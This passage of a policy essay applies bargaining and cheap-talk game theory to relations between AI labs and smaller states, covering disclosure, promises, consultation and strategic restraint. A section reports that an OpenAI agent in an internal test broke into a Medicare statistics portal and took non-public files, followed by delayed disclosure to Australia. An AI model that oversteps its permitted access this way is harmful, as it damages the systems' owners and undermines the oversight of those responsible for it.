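| 6.5 and 2.5 | 0.583 | 0.643 |
| 6.73 and 2.27 | 0.545 | 0.708 |

If the state minds being behind, the most stable split is 6.37 to 2.63. The lab still gets much more than half, but less than Nash's formula would give it. Envy also makes the deal more fragile. When both sides have a discount factor of 0.6, no split works with an envious state, although several would work if it didn't mind being behind.

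Paying the lab partly after delivery would ease the conflict, because it makes the deal more stable without widening the gap.

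## What dialogue and restraint by the stronger side can achieve

A lab that won't give a weaker partner a larger share can still talk to it. Through dialogue, the two sides can share information, settle on one of several possible agreements, and make promises that people dislike breaking, and the weaker side can raise objections. Each of these requires different conditions, so a lab that does one well may do another badly.

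### What a lab's word can convey

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one party can learn from another whose interests differ, when messages carry no penalty and nobody can check them. Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows it. The government wants the strictness of the rules, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger. The lab wants the rules to be laxer than that by a fixed amount, its *bias*. Each side loses the square of the distance between the rules it gets and the rules it wants.

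A lab with a bias of 0.1 wants strictness set 0.1 below its model's danger. If the government believed any figure it heard, the lab would report a danger of 0.7 as 0.6. The government would learn to add 0.1, the lab would go lower still, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. But the lab can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The government then sets the strictness at the middle of the range, 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A lab whose model has a danger of exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both. A lab with a safer model prefers 0.35 and one with a more dangerous model prefers 0.85, so neither has a reason to lie.

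| Lab's bias | The most detailed report the government can believe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, or above 0.87 |
| 0.10 | Below or above 0.70 |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.90 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

A warning from a biased lab is therefore much more informative than a reassurance. At a bias of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, a warning means the danger is above 0.9, while a reassurance means only that it is below 0.9.

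The lab suffers from this too. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 when it reports as it likes, but only 0.01 when a law makes it report the exact figure, because the government no longer has to guess. So a lab that doesn't yet know what it will find should want a disclosure law. Once it has bad news, it would prefer not to be bound by one, so this is another commitment problem.

People are somewhat more honest than the model predicts. In a 2006 experiment, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than their financial interests justified. Real governments can also run their own tests and remember who misled them. But where a government has no other source of information, the model is a reasonable guide to what the government can expect to hear.

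### Settling on an agreement

Repeated dealings can support many arrangements, including permanent mistrust, and talk can help the parties reach a better one. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 132 students in Potsdam. In each round, two players got 90 points each if both cooperated and 80 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 100 and the partner got 70 in one version of the game and 0 in the other. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. Some pairs could chat for 60 seconds before the first round.

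With these payoffs, cooperation can last only between players who trust each other enough. Suppose each player either cooperates until cheated or always cheats. If being cheated leaves a player with 70 points, cooperating is worthwhile when they think the chance that the other will cooperate is at least a third. If being cheated leaves them with nothing, that chance must be at least 80%.

| Cheated player gets | Trust needed | Average trust without chat | Average trust with chat | Cooperated in first round without chat | Cooperated in first round with chat |
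| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 33% | 55% | 82% | 51% | 97% |
| 0 | 80% | 35% | 85% | 22% | 78% |

The trust figures come from the first of five games, while the cooperation figures are averages over all five. In the riskier version, a minute of chat raised average trust from far below the level needed to just above it. By the fifth game, average trust had fallen to 68%, and 70% of players cooperated in the first round. The position of a small state that has rebuilt its hospitals around one lab's model is closer to the riskier version.

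The chat worked because cooperation was already worthwhile for players who trusted each other. It would do less in the running example's one-off deal, where the lab would still get 95 by breaking its promise and 65 by keeping it.

Talking also helps when the parties are unequal and disagree about who should give up what. In 1994 Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker published experiments in which groups of eight people shared a resource that paid everyone less if they overused it, and half of each group could use much more of it than the others. When they could talk face to face, the groups agreed on how to share the cuts and earned considerably more, even though nobody could enforce the agreement. The pairs in Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's threshold game, who often gave too much or too little, might also have done better if they could have talked. But every player in the shared-resource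 game could lower the others' earnings, whereas a state that the lab can easily do without has less leverage in such talks.

### Promises that people dislike breaking

A promise can change behaviour even when there is no penalty for breaking it, because many people feel bad about doing so. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one player choose between ending the game with $5 each and trusting a second player. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second had kept the $14 or rolled badly.

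Without messages, 56% of first players trusted the second player, and 44% of second players rolled the die. When the second players could first write a message, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. A first player who trusts earns $10 on average if the second player rolls and nothing otherwise. Trusting was therefore worth about $4.40 without messages, less than the $5 for staying out, and about $6.70 with them.

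The effect depends on who makes the promise and how. When Charness and Dufwenberg later limited players to a ready-made promise, it had much less effect than a message in the players' own words. A memorandum that officials copy from the last one may have the same weakness.

Christoph Vanberg (2008) let pairs of players exchange messages, then moved some players to new partners who had received promises from somebody else. Players kept their own promises more often than the ones they inherited. A minister or chief executive who takes over a predecessor's commitments also inherits promises, and turnover in AI policy is fast. The American testing centre had several directors in 2026.

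The players in the 2006 experiment also gave up only $4 by keeping their word. A manager who breaks a promise may gain billions for his company and can tell himself that he owes the money to shareholders, so I expect dislike of breaking promises to matter less between a lab and a state than between two students.

### The value of being heard

The weaker side may want to object even if it expects to gain nothing. For *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, Xiao and Houser had 296 students play the ultimatum game with $20 per pair. In one version, responders could write to the proposer when they gave their answer. One accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Responders refused 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less when they couldn't send messages, and 6 of 19 when they could.

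The difference only just passes a one-sided statistical test and would narrowly fail a two-sided one. If it is real, letting the weaker player send messages had the awkward effect of making a low offer the most profitable one. Responders refused half of the $4 offers without messages and a fifth with them, so a proposer who kept $16 would have made $8.00 on average without messages and $12.80 with them. Offering $8 would have made about $10.80 in both cases.

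Proposers did not take advantage of this, but they weren't more generous either. Although they knew that responders could write to them, they offered about the same amounts as in the version without messages.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023), people played against a series of computer-controlled partners and could pay to punish them. In both experiments, with 203 and 1,681 people, those who could tell cheating partners about their feelings punished them slightly less. In the larger experiment, a third group recorded their feelings without sending them. This group punished cheats as much as people who could not express their feelings, and cooperated less. A consultation website whose submissions nobody reads may likewise fail to reduce punishment and make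 people less cooperative.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, doubt that anger explains refusals. They measured brain activity and facial expressions, and also ran a version in which a refusal cost the proposer nothing. Responders refused much less often in that version, although refusing would have shown their anger just as well. They seem to have cared about changing what the proposer got, which listening to them does not do.

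People feel better treated when someone listens to them, even if it is too late to affect the decision. In a 1990 study by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a work target was fairer if they could comment before the experimenter set it. Even those who could comment only afterwards, when nothing could change, thought it somewhat fairer than those who could not comment at all. So a ministry that feels respected after a meeting has learned little about whether the meeting influenced any decision.

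### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released in November.

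The damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The quarrel was mostly about what happened next:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| Early September | Deputy prime minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
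| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |

The hack went unnoticed for eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for four more before telling Australia. OpenAI said it spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has good reason to check the facts before telling a government that it hacked the government's server, but OpenAI could have reported the hole in the server before it finished investigating its own agent. Home affairs minister Tony Burke has said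 that in the age of AI, vulnerabilities are exploited about 10 hours after they are discovered, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Services Australia's server stayed open for at least another 29 days to anyone who found the same hole.

The two sides were in contact at the highest level through the meeting with Marles, about a week before the email, but the company evidently didn't give Australia the news it most needed, which was the breach. Altman may not have known about it. If so, a company's openness depends on whether its security team's findings reach the people who talk to governments.

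Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York after speaking to Altman. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. Altman conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government had its own failings. Its security agencies missed the intrusion, staff checked the inbox once a day, and the news took nine days to get from there to the prime minister's office.

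By then OpenAI had a framework for reporting misconduct by its models, which it published on 16 September together with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, probably because cases that affect outsiders go through a slower process. Delaying public disclosure makes sense, since early notice could help attackers find a vulnerability that hasn't been fixed, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

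### What Australia changed

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties, to require companies to report breaches within a fixed time, and possibly to make it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. It intends to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI will probably face no consequences, because the government concluded that the breach broke no existing law.

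In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for now, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Crawford and Sobel's model gives a reason to believe them. A company that can't yet know what its next embarrassment will be does better if governments can trust its reports. A less flattering reason is that a law would put rivals under the same burden.

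The duty will be hard to enforce, because Australia learned of this breach only from the company that caused it. Suppose a company loses 5 units by reporting a breach, counting both embarrassment and any penalty, and an unreported breach comes to light one time in 20. For reporting to be the better choice, the company must lose at least 100 when its silence is exposed. The review would give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. If that cut the loss from reporting to 2, a loss of 40 on exposure would be enough.

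Australia's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos went better. Devdiscourse's *Australia Joins Forces with Anthropic to Tackle Cybersecurity Challenges* reports that the Australian government began working with the company on the risks after Anthropic announced what the model could do. The difference between the two cases may reflect the labs' incentives rather than greater openness at Anthropic. A lab that has found flaws in other people's software wants governments to know about them, and the news advertises its product, while a lab whose own agent has broken into a ministry would rather the news came out late and quietly. How a lab handles the first kind of news is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the second.

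### Strategic restraint

Restraint goes further than talk, because the stronger side gives up some of its freedom to act. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the best-known argument for it in a 1998–99 article on the American-led order after the Second World War, and in his book *After Victory* (2001). A state that comes out of a war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, including itself. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. In Ikenberry's account, the United States calmed both fears by tying itself to its allies through bodies such as NATO and by letting them influence its decisions. American democracy helped, because allies could follow policy debates in Washington and lobby to influence them.

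The leading state restrains itself because its advantage will shrink. Suppose that 100 is available in each of two periods and that mutual suspicion wastes 10 of it. If the leading state simply used its power, it would get 75 in the first period, at its height, and 35 in the second, after its decline. The others would get 15 and then 55. If institutions remove the suspicion and fix the split at 60–40, the leader gets 120 over the two periods instead of 110, and the others get 80 instead of 70. The leader gives up 15 in the first period, when everyone can see the sacrifice, and gains 25 in the second.

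Frontier labs expect their position to strengthen, whereas the United States in the 1940s expected its own to weaken. A lab that would get 35 now and 75 later without an agreement gains overall from one that gives it 60 in each period. But the gain comes first, and in the second period the lab can get 75 by leaving. The argument that explains American restraint therefore gives little reason to expect restraint from a company that expects to grow stronger. It applies better to a lab that fears its rivals, or cheap open models, will soon catch up.

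Realists, who think that power rather than rules decides how states behave, reply that institutions don't constrain strong states at all. John Mearsheimer made the general case in the 1990s, and Randall Schweller answered Ikenberry's book in 2001, arguing that the Soviet threat explains the postwar order better than American self-restraint does. The United States has abandoned commitments when it suited its interests. In August 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, the central promise of the postwar monetary system, without consulting the allies who relied on it.

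The 1971 case weakens the claim that institutions bind strong states, but not the claim that they make leaving harmful to the state that leaves. The United States returned to negotiate new exchange rates within months, and NATO outlived the Soviet Union. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when the White House blocked Britain's access to new models and then reversed its decision. The realists are right that a weaker state can't count on institutions to restrain a stronger one in a crisis, but Ikenberry seems closer to the truth about how stronger states behave in ordinary times.

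Even when the stronger side restrains itself, the weaker side can gain little. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, model a leader who promises to answer cooperation with cooperation only some of the time. In their example, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0.5 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.75 and the victim gets 0. If the leader answers cooperation with cooperation 80% of the time, it gets 1.15 on average and the follower gets 0.8. The follower accepts because it would get only 0.5 if cooperation broke down.

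This unequal deal is also more stable than the equal one. To deter the leader from breaking its promise, the follower has to withdraw cooperation for 0.92 rounds per breach, compared with 1.5 rounds under the equal deal, where both always cooperate. But a greedy leader could promise to cooperate only 51% of the time, keep that promise, and leave the follower with a payoff of 0.51.

### What restraint by a lab would look like

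A small state dealing with a lab risks domination if the lab rewrites the terms and abandonment if it withdraws the model. Guaranteed notice would help against both. In the running example, investing is worthwhile for the state if the chance of continued access is above about 29%. If the lab must give a year's notice before ending access, and the state can use that year to change suppliers and end up with 8 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 7%. Raising the state's share from 35 to 40 would lower it only to 25%, so notice does far more to make the state confident enough to invest, and the lab may give up less by offering it.

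A lab can promise advance notice only of its own decisions. The June directive gave Anthropic no time to warn its foreign customers, and a contract with Anthropic could not have changed that. A lab can promise to tell customers as soon as it learns of such an order and, if its home government allows it, let them keep a working copy of the model.

Existing agreements do little to restrain the stronger side. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic creates no legal duties, and Singapore's gives the country no priority access to new models. Both provide for regular conversation, which is useful for exchanging technical knowledge, but neither obliges Anthropic to wait for an answer before it acts.

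NATO faced this problem in 1956, after Britain and France had attacked Egypt without consulting their allies. The foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway reported that consultation had to go beyond passing on information and take place "in the early stages of policy formation, and before national positions become fixed". By that standard, OpenAI's email only notified Services Australia, and did so slowly. The Australian government came closer to consulting the labs, because it heard their evidence to parliament before it had written its bill.

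### Telling the difference

A weaker party can judge a dialogue by comparing the terms before and after, but not by its tone. If a ministry writes down a lab's first offer and its own requests, it can see after a few rounds whether any request changed the offer. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, this comparison would have shown that the proposers gave up nothing.

A state can test whether a lab is open to changing its terms by making a request that the lab would usually refuse if it only wanted to placate the state. Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is open. An open lab grants a request that requires a moderate sacrifice 80% of the time, and the other kind grants it 20% of the time. If the lab agrees, the state can raise its estimate to 80%, and a second such concession raises it to 94%. If the lab refuses the first request, the estimate falls to 20%. The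 request has to require some sacrifice, because both kinds of lab would readily agree to something like another workshop.

Asking for a reporting deadline is a good way to test a lab's sincerity, because a deadline means some embarrassment and legal work for an honest lab but is a much greater burden on one that prefers to manage its own bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic have both welcomed the principle, and Australia hasn't yet settled how long companies will have. If either company lobbies next year for a period long enough to cover the four weeks that OpenAI took to report, Canberra will know that the company's support for the principle meant little.
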